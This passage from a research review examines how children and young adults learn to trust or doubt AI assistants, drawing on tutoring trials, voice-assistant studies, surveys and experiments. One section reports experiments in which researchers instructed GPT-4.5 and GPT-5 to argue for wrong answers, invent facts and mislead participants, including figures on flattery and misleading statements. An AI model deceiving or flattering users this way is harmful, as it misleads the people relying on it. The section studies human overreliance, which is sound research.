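Other trials in 2026 found that students learned more with AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the maths tests.

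A teacher introduced each lesson, had pupils work in pairs with the chatbot Gemini, and then led a class discussion. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained a question to guide the pupils' thinking, and only 2% contained a direct solution. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, so the teaching may have helped least for those with the weakest checking skills.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, with 7,200 students. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to classes that had not yet started using the tools. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish one, so the two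 results do not come from competing groups of researchers.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, a trial at the University of Maryland by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, appeared to show the opposite. It followed 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors, some of whom added an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online activities 0.90 standard deviations lower than those without it. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

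But the assistant can hardly have caused such a large loss directly. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If it all came from students who used the assistant, they would have had to lose almost two standard deviations each, enough to take an average student into the bottom 3%. Access might have affected students who never used it indirectly, for example by making AI use in general seem more acceptable. The loss could also reflect chance differences between instructors, since there were only 30 of them and final grades depend partly on who marks them.

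The Maryland trial is better evidence of what happens when nobody plans how students will use AI. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. The others had the default mode, which gave answers directly.

Together, the trials suggest that students build skill with AI when they have to do some of the thinking before they see the answer. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, based on an experiment with maths practice in which AI help seemed most useful when it was part of a structure that made students learn from their mistakes. Withholding answers does not guarantee a gain, since students who used GPT Tutor, which did so, only avoided a loss. Children also may not use AI this way at home, where an assistant will usually just answer and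 no teacher is there to ask for an attempt first. Growing up with AI could therefore build or weaken the skill needed to check it, depending on how adults arrange its use.

Most of these trials tested whether students could do the work themselves, and none tested whether they rejected wrong answers from an AI system. The calculator experiments suggest that these two abilities are related, because more numerate students caught more errors. But the good estimators of 1980 show that a person can have the skill and still defer to the calculator.

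### How a chatbot differs from a calculator

A calculation has one correct answer, and a calculator's result is easy to check. Outside the laboratory, wrong answers mostly come from pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation, and entering the problem again usually reveals a slip. LaCour's altered calculator repeated the same error every time, which made the error unusually hard to catch. People can also check a result with a rough estimate, and the same method works for every sum of a given kind, so they need to learn it only once.

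A chatbot's errors are less regular than a calculator's. The same assistant can explain a theorem correctly and then invent a reference for it, and asking again may produce a different answer without showing which one is right. Users can't detect an invented court case with a rough estimate, so they have to know the subject or look it up, which may take longer than asking the original question did. A wrong number on a calculator also looks just like a right one, but a chatbot can give several fluent paragraphs of reasons to believe its mistake.

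Chatbots are in some ways easier to check than calculators, because they can show intermediate steps and give sources to users who can follow a proof or open a link. Users also have more reason to be suspicious of chatbots. Hardly anyone expects a calculator to be wrong, but the students interviewed about AI systems already complained that the systems invented facts. Studies of calculators may therefore underestimate how often people will doubt a chatbot.

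The effect of real-life wording probably carries over better. Students were more likely to question 114 when it was somebody's age, because they knew enough about the world to rule it out. Similarly, a reader who knows roughly when railways arrived will question an essay that says Napoleon took a train to Moscow, however well it is written.

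## Young children with voice assistants and robots

Children who could talk to a smart speaker before they could read are the closest we have to people who grew up with AI assistants. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of American children had a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, at home. Psychologists have studied how young children decide whether to believe such machines, mostly by adapting a task used to study trust in people.

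### The selective-trust task

Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, showed Canadian preschoolers a young woman and a small humanoid robot called Nao. The robot named each familiar object correctly, but the woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog. The children then saw unfamiliar objects, such as the top of a turkey baster. According to a Concordia University news release, *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023), the woman and the robot gave each of these a different nonsense name, such as "mido" or "toma", and the experimenter asked the child what it was called. A child who remembered that the robot had named the familiar objects correctly should choose the robot's word.

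In another version, each child meets only one informant, which has been either right or wrong about the familiar objects, and then decides whether to accept a new word from it. This is more like using a smart speaker at home, where children often have no second answer to compare.

Neither version measures the acceptance gap, because the new words are made up and none is right or wrong. The task measures what Lee and See call resolution, which here means whether a child trusts a good source more than a bad one. The informants are also usually right every time or wrong every time. A child could do the task perfectly and still not know which answers to reject from an assistant that is right nine times out of ten.

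### Machines that get familiar things wrong

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, tested 180 Chinese children who were just over four on average. Each child met a voice assistant, a robot or a person who had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted or distrusted the machines according to their past accuracy, but they generally trusted people even after hearing them make mistakes. By this measure, their trust in machines was better calibrated than their trust in people.

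Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* reports a similar result from Singapore, where Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin tested 120 children aged three to five in 2017 and 2018. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Those under about four years and seven months were more willing to accept new words from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot, while older children distrusted both. Leniency towards inaccurate people therefore seems to fade before the age of five or so, and the younger children did not extend it to robots.

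In Baumann's experiment, five-year-olds learned significantly more words from Nao, the accurate robot, than from the inaccurate woman, but three-year-olds showed no preference. The researchers got the same result when they replaced Nao with Cozmo, a robot shaped like a small truck. The five-year-olds also knew that Nao had mechanical insides, so they hadn't mistaken it for a person. But the robot was always the accurate one, so a child who just liked robots would have given the same answers.

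Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) separated liking robots from noticing accuracy. They showed 111 children aged three to six a person and a robot, and varied whether one or both were reliable. The children preferred whichever had been right, but when both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. Some of the five-year-olds' preference in Baumann's experiment may therefore have been a liking for robots. In signal detection theory, such a liking is a response bias rather than sensitivity to errors.

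Some children also notice whether a machine is accurate but do not act on what they notice. *The Psychologist* describes research in which young children trusted accurate humanoid robots over inaccurate ones. With another kind of machine, they recognised which one had been accurate but did not consistently trust it afterwards. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found that three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, while five-year-olds followed the robot.

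### Schoolchildren compared with adults

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play an eight-round game. In each round, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names for it. A partner on video, either the robot Nao or a woman, suggested one of the names, the player chose, and the game immediately showed who was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, the partner admitted a mistake, apologised for it or gloated about having given the wrong answer on purpose.

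| Round | Errors seen so far | Children who followed the partner | Adults who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

The ranges cover the different partners and reactions. A player choosing at random would have agreed with the partner a third of the time.

Flanagan and her co-authors compared the share of rounds in which each player followed the partner before and after seeing an error. That share fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. Four- and five-year-olds did not differ significantly from either group. This comparison comes closer to measuring the acceptance gap than the usual task does, because the game had right and wrong answers, although players could only guess which were right from the partner's record.

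The schoolchildren's advantage over the adults probably has more to do with age than with familiarity with machines. The schoolchildren were born in the 2010s and the adults were 34 on average, but the four- and five-year-olds had grown up with the same technology as the schoolchildren, or newer, and showed no clear advantage over the adults. The measure also combined players who had a robot partner with players who had a human one, and Flanagan and her colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adults were slower than children to lose trust in inaccurate people. The difference may also reflect how the sessions ran, because the adults played alone online while an experimenter guided each child.

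The children's quicker loss of trust may not serve them well elsewhere. In the game, the partner never gave another correct answer, so players were right to stop listening. But someone who abandoned a generally reliable assistant after two errors would rely on it too little. Flanagan and her colleagues suggest that adults give up more slowly because they have learned that sources are rarely right or wrong all the time.

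The older children were also more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a woman who did. An apology is no evidence that the next answer will be right, and in this game the next answer was never right.

### Trust without a track record

In some experiments, children's trust in machines rises with age when they have no evidence of accuracy. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 90 Chinese children aged four to six and 30 adults chose between a Xiaomi smart speaker and a woman when the two gave conflicting names for invented objects or conflicting advice on the customs of an invented people. Six-year-olds sided with the speaker more often than four- and five-year-olds did, and adults did so more often still.

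In a second experiment, with 90 children aged three to five and another 30 adults, the researchers said which of the two sources would be wrong and then demonstrated it with familiar objects. All age groups now preferred the accurate source, although three-year-olds were less sensitive to accuracy. Adults' greater trust in the speaker in the first experiment was thus a starting assumption that they gave up when they had a reason to.

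Children can refine this starting assumption as they grow up. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared children aged four to five with children aged seven to eight in two studies of 80 children each. The older children trusted the voice assistant more for facts and the experimenter's friend more for personal information about the experimenter. Lee and See would call this specificity, because the children's trust depended on the kind of question. It is an improvement in calibration, but it doesn't help a child decide whether a particular fact is true.

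Haber and her co-authors tested whether children judge the content of an answer. They read children aged four to six two explanations of a scientific fact, one from a voice assistant and one from a person. One explanation gave a cause (for example, fish take in water through their gills), and the other was circular (fish breathe under the water and do not live on land). A child can notice that the circular one explains nothing without knowing the right answer. Yet the 143 children who chose between the assistant and another child mostly preferred the assistant, whether or not its explanations were circular.

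The results were more mixed among the 167 children who chose between the assistant and a teacher. They still preferred the assistant overall, but they were more likely to side with it over the five questions if it had given the better explanations. When the teacher had given the better explanations, children were evenly divided over who was better at answering science questions. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the teacher, because the children knew the teacher only from a picture and said they knew most about the assistant.

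Chinese children showed the opposite preference in an earlier experiment by Danovitch and two colleagues, described in MIT Technology Review. When asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, children aged five to eight overwhelmingly believed a teacher's answer of 700 days over the internet's answer of 600 (the correct figure is 687). They also preferred answers from other children to those from the internet. The two experiments differ in country, age, device and date, so comparing them can't show whether children have become more trusting of machines.

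Choosing to ask a machine is also different from believing it. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), 30 American children aged five and six could ask an Amazon Echo or a person where some unfamiliar animals lived. The children preferred to ask the Echo, but when the two disagreed, they were not significantly more likely to believe it. The Echo was right every time. For example, it said the tarsier, a small primate, lived in the Philippines and Asia, while the person said Alaska and Antarctica. Most adults would easily pick the right answer, but the children didn't know enough about tarsiers, and perhaps about Antarctica, to do the same.

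### Errors that children can see

Whenever children tracked accuracy in these experiments, they found out about errors immediately. In some cases they already knew the right answer, such as that a car is not a book. In Flanagan's game the words were new, but a buzzer and a red cross followed every wrong guess. In the second Chinese experiment, the researchers told the children in advance who would be wrong. Outside the laboratory, a child who asks an assistant about something unfamiliar gets no such help, nor do adults when nobody tells them whether a chatbot was right.

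Children can create this condition themselves by asking questions they already know the answer to. MIT Technology Review reports that Danovitch's four-year-old son asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, what colour shirt he was wearing. This test is sensible but limited, because an assistant that can't see a shirt may still answer questions about Mars correctly. A chatbot could also pass every test a child can set and then give a made-up answer about something the child has never studied.

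Children are better at spotting a chatbot's errors when they know the subject, just as skill in the task helped with the altered calculators. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's errors on those topics, and other research in which children were more likely to overtrust AI on unfamiliar subjects.

Errors that children can see may make them more careful about claims they can't judge. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) reports two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. In the first, 60 children judged ten statements about animals. Some children heard only true statements, and others heard some false ones. All were then told that "zorpies", a kind of alien, all have three eyes under their glasses.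 Before accepting or rejecting this, they could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies. Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false ones checked 6.6.

The extra checking matters if the claim is false. Suppose that four of the 20 zorpies do not have three eyes. A child who checks two at random has a 37% chance of finding at least one, and a child who checks seven has an 85% chance. The researchers simulated cases like this because the claim was true in their experiments. In the second experiment, the statements came from different voices, like a list of search results, and children checked more when a larger share of the earlier statements had been false.

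Neither experiment involved AI, and the test came straight after the animal statements, so the effect might not last. Checking was also easy because the child only had to look, whereas a child who doubts a chatbot's account of the Roman Empire first has to work out where to check it. But the result supports the worry that a child whose assistant is almost always right will learn to check less.

### Children with a smart speaker at home

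No published study appears to have tested whether children with a smart speaker or chatbot at home are better than other children at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A few studies have recorded home use while measuring something else. In Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's second study, having a voice assistant at home was unrelated to whether children preferred to ask an assistant or a person. Wojcik and her colleagues found no link between children's recent use of interactive devices and whom they asked or believed, but they had usable answers for only 25 children, and the most common amount of use on the previous day was zero minutes.

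Having a device at home is a poor measure of experience with it. *The Google family home*, a survey of 370 Dutch parents with smart speakers, notes that owning one does not guarantee active use. Haber and her co-authors collected information on how families used voice assistants but left it for a larger project. Li and her co-authors did not ask about home use, which they name as a limitation.

The most relevant evidence goes against the idea that familiarity helps. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025) asked 124 children aged five to twelve to choose the better of two smart speakers. Some questions were impossible to answer exactly, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. One speaker gave an exact figure, above 809 trillion, and the other said it did not know because nobody could answer precisely. Most children preferred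 the speaker that admitted ignorance, from about age eight for questions about the future and from ten for questions about enormous numbers.

Children who were familiar with smart speakers were more likely to prefer the impossible exact answers, even though they could have rejected those answers on their merits. This pattern was stronger among older children. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's printed coefficients fall outside their own confidence intervals. The study measured familiarity only as yes or no, based on parents' reports. It did not assign children to use smart speakers, so other differences between families may explain the result.

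The researchers suggest that children familiar with smart speakers may have used them as calculators or for help with homework. If so, they learned correctly that the device is good at sums, then applied that lesson to a question that only looks like a sum. More of the same use would not correct the mistake unless someone explained why the leaves can't be counted.

### Children and chatbots

There is still little research on children and chatbots. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) acknowledges in a briefing that the evidence lags behind the products. Most existing studies examine what children think of chatbots rather than which of their answers children accept.

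*Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in which 26 middle-school girls trusted ChatGPT too much at first. After the researchers deliberately showed them its limitations and mistakes, the girls became disillusioned with what it could do, though they remained optimistic about future versions. Deliberate exposure to errors can therefore lower trust, but the girls may not have become better calibrated, since a disillusioned user may also reject correct answers.

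Children may also mean something different by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots and chose traits such as how confident the chatbots should sound. Those aged 10 to 13 set significantly higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they did what they were built to do. Older students associated trust with chatbots that were open about how they worked and not overconfident. A ten-year-old who calls a chatbot trustworthy in a survey may therefore mean only that it works as intended, not that its answers are true.

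## Young adults with chatbots that are right or wrong

Surveys of how much young people trust chatbots seem to contradict one another, and they do not record whether the answers people trust are right, which experiments can do. The most thorough chatbot experiment tested students in their early twenties with an adviser that had always been right, had been right half the time, or had always been wrong.

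### What people say about their trust

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. On each of five topics, including health, elections and the law, between 63% and 71% of respondents said they trusted information from chatbots at least somewhat. Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds of trusting chatbots were between 3.27 and 4.54 times as high for people who used one at least weekly as for other respondents, depending on the topic. If half of the other respondents trusted chatbots on a topic, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that 80% of otherwise similar regular users did.

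Age mattered much less, and older people trusted chatbots more. Among people with the same pattern of use, gender, education and politics, Enock and Margetts found that each extra decade of age raised the odds of trust by 12–14% on elections, legal matters and health. A 60-year-old would have about 1.6 times the odds of a 20-year-old.

The link between use and trust could go in either direction, since people who trust chatbots have more reason to use them. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, so they were probably more at ease with technology than the country's population as a whole.

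American surveys find young people more negative about AI. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers people aged 14 to 29, about half of whom used generative AI at least weekly. Only 22% said AI made them excited, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier, and 31% said it made them angry. Among those with jobs, 69% said they would trust work done without AI more than work done with its help. As in the UK, frequent users were more positive. AI excited 44% of daily users, compared with 4% of people who never used it, but the figure for daily users had fallen 18 points in a year. The survey had 1,572 respondents, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

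Two surveys in England seem to contradict each other. In August 2026, the polling company Public First questioned more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 for a report by the historian Anthony Seldon and the technology entrepreneur Tim Bunting. Nearly half would trust AI over a human to check a fact, according to Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking* (2026). A year earlier, YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18, according to The Independent. AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) reports that only 6% of respondents who talked to chatbots trusted them more than a real person.

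*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), a small Japanese study, compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Of the students, 84% had used a chatbot, compared with 12% of the older group, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their general trust in AI.

Tamura and his colleagues also asked everyone to judge two moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five, then showed them an argument by ChatGPT against whatever they had decided. Depending on the dilemma, 23–32% of the students and 39–41% of the older people reversed their judgment. This difference was not statistically significant, though the older people shifted their ratings further on one dilemma. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change their minds, but neither trust in AI nor having used a chatbot predicted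 who would. However, nearly all the experienced users were young, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from that of age, and a yes-or-no question about past use is a crude measure of experience.

### Why the surveys disagree

Most of these results are compatible, because the surveys asked about different things. Enock and Margetts asked whether people trusted the information that chatbots give. Gallup asked mainly about feelings and about AI's effects on learning and work. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 61% of Americans under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, about 20 points more than among those aged 65 and over. A student who expects AI to ruin the job market for illustrators can still trust what a chatbot says about photosynthesis.

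Survey answers also depend on what people are comparing AI with. Gallup's workers compared AI-assisted work with unaided work, and may have been thinking about effort or honesty as much as accuracy. In the English surveys, "a human" who checks a fact might be a librarian or a classmate, while the "real person" teenagers compare with a chatbot may well be a friend they confide in. A teenager could sensibly prefer the chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and the friend for advice about a break-up. The two English samples also differed in age and date, and the 6% figure covers only those who talked to chatbots.

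None of this measures calibration, because the researchers did not know how often the chatbots had been right. Two regular users may trust a chatbot on health equally, one because they checked its answers and found them correct, and the other because they never found out which ones were wrong.

Survey questions about checking come a little closer to measuring calibrated trust, since they concern behaviour. *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a King's College London survey in which the vast majority of university students said they had found problems in AI output, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it. The figures don't show whether students checked the answers that most needed it.

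### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues controlled how often the chatbot was right and recorded what people did. In each of their four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in every answer. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would have the smoother surface. The questions were so hard that students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

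Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, it established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. They had warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong.

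| Experiment | Correct answers shown afterwards? | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, question they were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, question they were least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students, question they were surest of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, question they were surest of and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
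| 4: 140 adults with a chatbot, question they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: 123 adults with a human adviser, question they were sure of | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are the share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

The students in Experiment 1, whose mean age was 21.6, saw the correct answer after each conversation. They came to rely more on the adviser that had always been right than on the one that had always been wrong. But 61% followed an adviser they had just seen make four mistakes in a row. Some would have changed their answers anyway, because this was the question they had been least sure of. Jones and his colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%.

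Experiment 2 was the same except that students never saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. Because the two experiments took place at different times, the researchers repeated the comparison in Experiment 3, randomly assigning students to get feedback or not. The last question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and on it the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students followed an adviser that had always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% and 48% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

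Another 217 students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. Just 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The chatbot's arguments therefore accounted for much of its influence.

Experiment 4 replaced the students with American adults, aged 37 on average, and compared advice from a chatbot with advice from another participant. Across all the conversations, 83% of people ended up agreeing with the chatbot and 65% with the human. People already agreed with the chatbot more often in the first conversation, before it had a track record. In general, people's reliance on the chatbots started high and fell when they learned of errors.

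### What feedback taught them

Feedback taught people which adviser to follow, which Lee and See call resolution, but not which answers to reject. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, the adviser was right for about half the students and wrong for the others. Students switched to its answer in 76% of cases where it was right and 82% where it was wrong. This acceptance gap of minus six points is not significantly different from zero. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

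Experiment 3 shows how feedback can backfire. Feedback cut the share of students who followed the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%, but the share who followed the adviser that had always been right rose from 38% to 67%, and on this question that adviser was wrong too. It was reasonable for the students to believe a source that had been correct four times out of four, but doing so meant giving up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. People overseeing a very reliable system are in much the same position, because its good record is a reason to believe it on the rare occasion when it fails.

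People were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they were confident in their own. Jones and his colleagues pooled the first conversations of all four experiments with the last ones of every experiment except the third, keeping only those in which the chatbot had disagreed with the participant. People switched in 81% of cases where the chatbot was right and 71% where it was wrong. This ten-point gap is similar to the 14-point gap Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets, though people in those datasets followed AI advice far less often. In Jones and his colleagues' statistical model, the gap was about one point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

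That helps less than it might, because people usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and because confidence was a poor guide to knowledge in these experiments. Participants got 45% of the answers wrong when they were at least 90% confident.

Rejecting a chatbot's false answers did not make students trust it less. In Experiment 3, students who received no feedback adopted the chatbot's answer in 81% of the early disagreements where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong, so they had some sense during the conversations of when it was wrong. Yet by the last question they were no less willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong every time. Jones and his colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a person could reject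 quite a few of a chatbot's answers without becoming more wary of the next one.

Students' ratings of the adviser were sometimes more accurate than their decisions about whether to follow it. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the other two, although they followed all three equally. In Experiment 1, most students followed the always-wrong adviser on the last question, but afterwards they rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7. A survey alone would have made these students look better calibrated than they were.

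Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start but were no harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, people who scored higher on a scale of willingness to think hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

### How far the results reach

The five conversations took place in a single session and lasted about a minute each, whereas people use real assistants for months or years. Participants received no reward for being right. The chatbot was also instructed to mislead, while most mistakes by ordinary assistants are unintentional. A chatbot that argues for a falsehood as hard as it can may be more convincing than one that is simply mistaken.

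The experiments made it unusually easy, though, to learn which adviser to trust, because one was always right and the other always wrong. Real assistants differ by much less. If students couldn't tell the two advisers apart without feedback, they would be very unlikely to notice that one assistant is right 98% of the time and another 95%. But the individual answers were unusually hard to judge, because the researchers picked questions that most people find confusing. Students would probably catch more errors in a subject they had studied.

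The experiments also do not directly test the effect of growing up with AI. The students were already about 19 when ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers did not compare participants by age or by how long they had used chatbots. The adults in Experiment 4 were older on average, but they had different questions and a different model, and all received feedback. People with no experience of chatbots might have done worse than these students. The results do show that whatever experience the students had was not enough to make up for the missing feedback.

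Feedback seems to matter at every age, since young children also adjusted their trust when they could see a machine's errors. Outside the laboratory, the quality of feedback depends a lot on the task. A programmer finds out within seconds that code does not run, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application may hear nothing for a month, and can't tell from a rejection whether the chatbot's advice was at fault.

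### How often people question real answers

In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, users questioned more than a quarter of the checkable answers they replied to, but the questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users in the top tenth questioned the answer in at least 71% of their replies. This top tenth included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5% of those that began with a writing task. One likely explanation is that a failed program makes it obvious that something is wrong, unlike a dull or inaccurate paragraph.

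People who had just questioned one answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from a decrease of three points to an increase of eight, depending on the method. This fits the experiments, where people who doubted one answer did not come to doubt the adviser.

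Users often had little to check an answer against. About 32% of the chatbots' answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but a small manual check suggested that a third of these did not. Only 1.3% contained a web address, though the records may be missing some links that users saw on screen.

These records have no ages, so they can't show whether younger users question answers more. They also leave out anyone who read an answer, checked it elsewhere and said nothing. Users had chosen to share many of the conversations publicly, and those may not be typical.

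### Why daily use teaches so little

If an assistant gets one answer in 50 wrong and its user notices one error in five, the user learns of a mistake once in every 250 answers. At ten answers a day, that happens every 25 days, or about 15 times a year. The user also believes nearly 60 wrong answers a year without finding out.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors the user notices | Answers per lesson | Days per lesson, at ten answers a day | Error rate as the user sees it |
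|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | 250 | 25 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 50 | All | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 | 2,500 | 250 | 0.04% |

The unnoticed errors also mislead the user, who counts them as right answers. In this example the assistant is wrong 2% of the time but seems to be wrong only 0.4%, so someone who learned accurately from experience would still trust it too much. More practice would only make them surer of the wrong figure.

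Users notice so few errors that it is hard for them to compare assistants. If a second assistant is wrong twice as often, in one answer out of 25, a user who gets 250 answers from each will notice, on average, one error by the better assistant and two by the worse. But numbers this small vary a lot by chance. The user has a 26% chance of noticing two or more errors by the better assistant, and a 41% chance of noticing one or none by the worse. Many users would reasonably conclude that the two were equally good, or that the worse one was better.

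The lessons are also spread over many subjects. Someone who divides their questions evenly among ten subjects, from cooking to tax law, would get one or two lessons a year in each, far too few to learn that an assistant is reliable on recipes but not on tax. The lessons become even rarer as assistants improve, which may be one reason people show more automation bias with more accurate systems.

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out some ways people learn faster. One memorable mistake can teach a general rule. A student caught citing a book that does not exist may check every reference from then on, including those from other assistants. People also hear about errors that happened to others. In Gallup's survey, 59% of school pupils had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those had discussed the risk of relying on it too much. But a parent's warning is a form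 of teaching, and a child could receive it without having used an assistant much.

Noticing more errors is the most effective change in the table. A user who caught every mistake would learn five times as fast and would see the true error rate. Catching them all would require knowing the subject well or looking things up even when nothing seemed wrong.

### When the model changes

Even the lessons users do learn can go out of date, because companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during Jones and his colleagues' research, so they had to use GPT-5 for the fourth experiment. The two versions date from February and August 2025, a little over five months apart. At one lesson every 25 days, a daily user would have learned of about six errors by the first model before the second arrived.

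GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 behaved differently under the same kind of instructions. GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down when a participant argued back. Across all the experiments, the chatbots did this almost exclusively when defending a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 conversations in which they defended a true one. An observant user could therefore have learned that a chatbot that backed down had probably been defending a false answer. Users of GPT-5 had no such clue because it never backed down in its 702 conversations. It also flattered participants much less than GPT-4.5, in 8% of comparable conversations against 40%. But when it argued for a false answer, it made misleading statements more often, in 84% of conversations against 66%.

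Old lessons can also make people trust a chatbot too little. Someone who learned that early chatbots were bad at arithmetic, and who still redoes every sum by hand, now spends a lot of time repeating correct work. A person who starts using assistants at six will have seen dozens of models by 18. Some of what they learn will last, such as the habit of looking up a reference before citing it. But they will often have to revise their beliefs about which subjects an assistant gets wrong, based on only the few errors they notice in each new model.

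## An aircraft identification test in nine countries and at West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) compared participants by age and by knowledge of AI, neither of which Jones and his colleagues had done. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults advice that could be wrong and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a job that fairly junior military personnel might do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then gave the same task to the West Point cadets they call AI natives, and compared them with civilians of the same age.

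### The task

Participants had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practiced on five aircraft, with a clear view and no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Ten more aircraft followed, with ten or seven seconds for each. The first five pictures hid part of the aircraft but left enough visible to work out the answer. The last five completely hid one of the three features.

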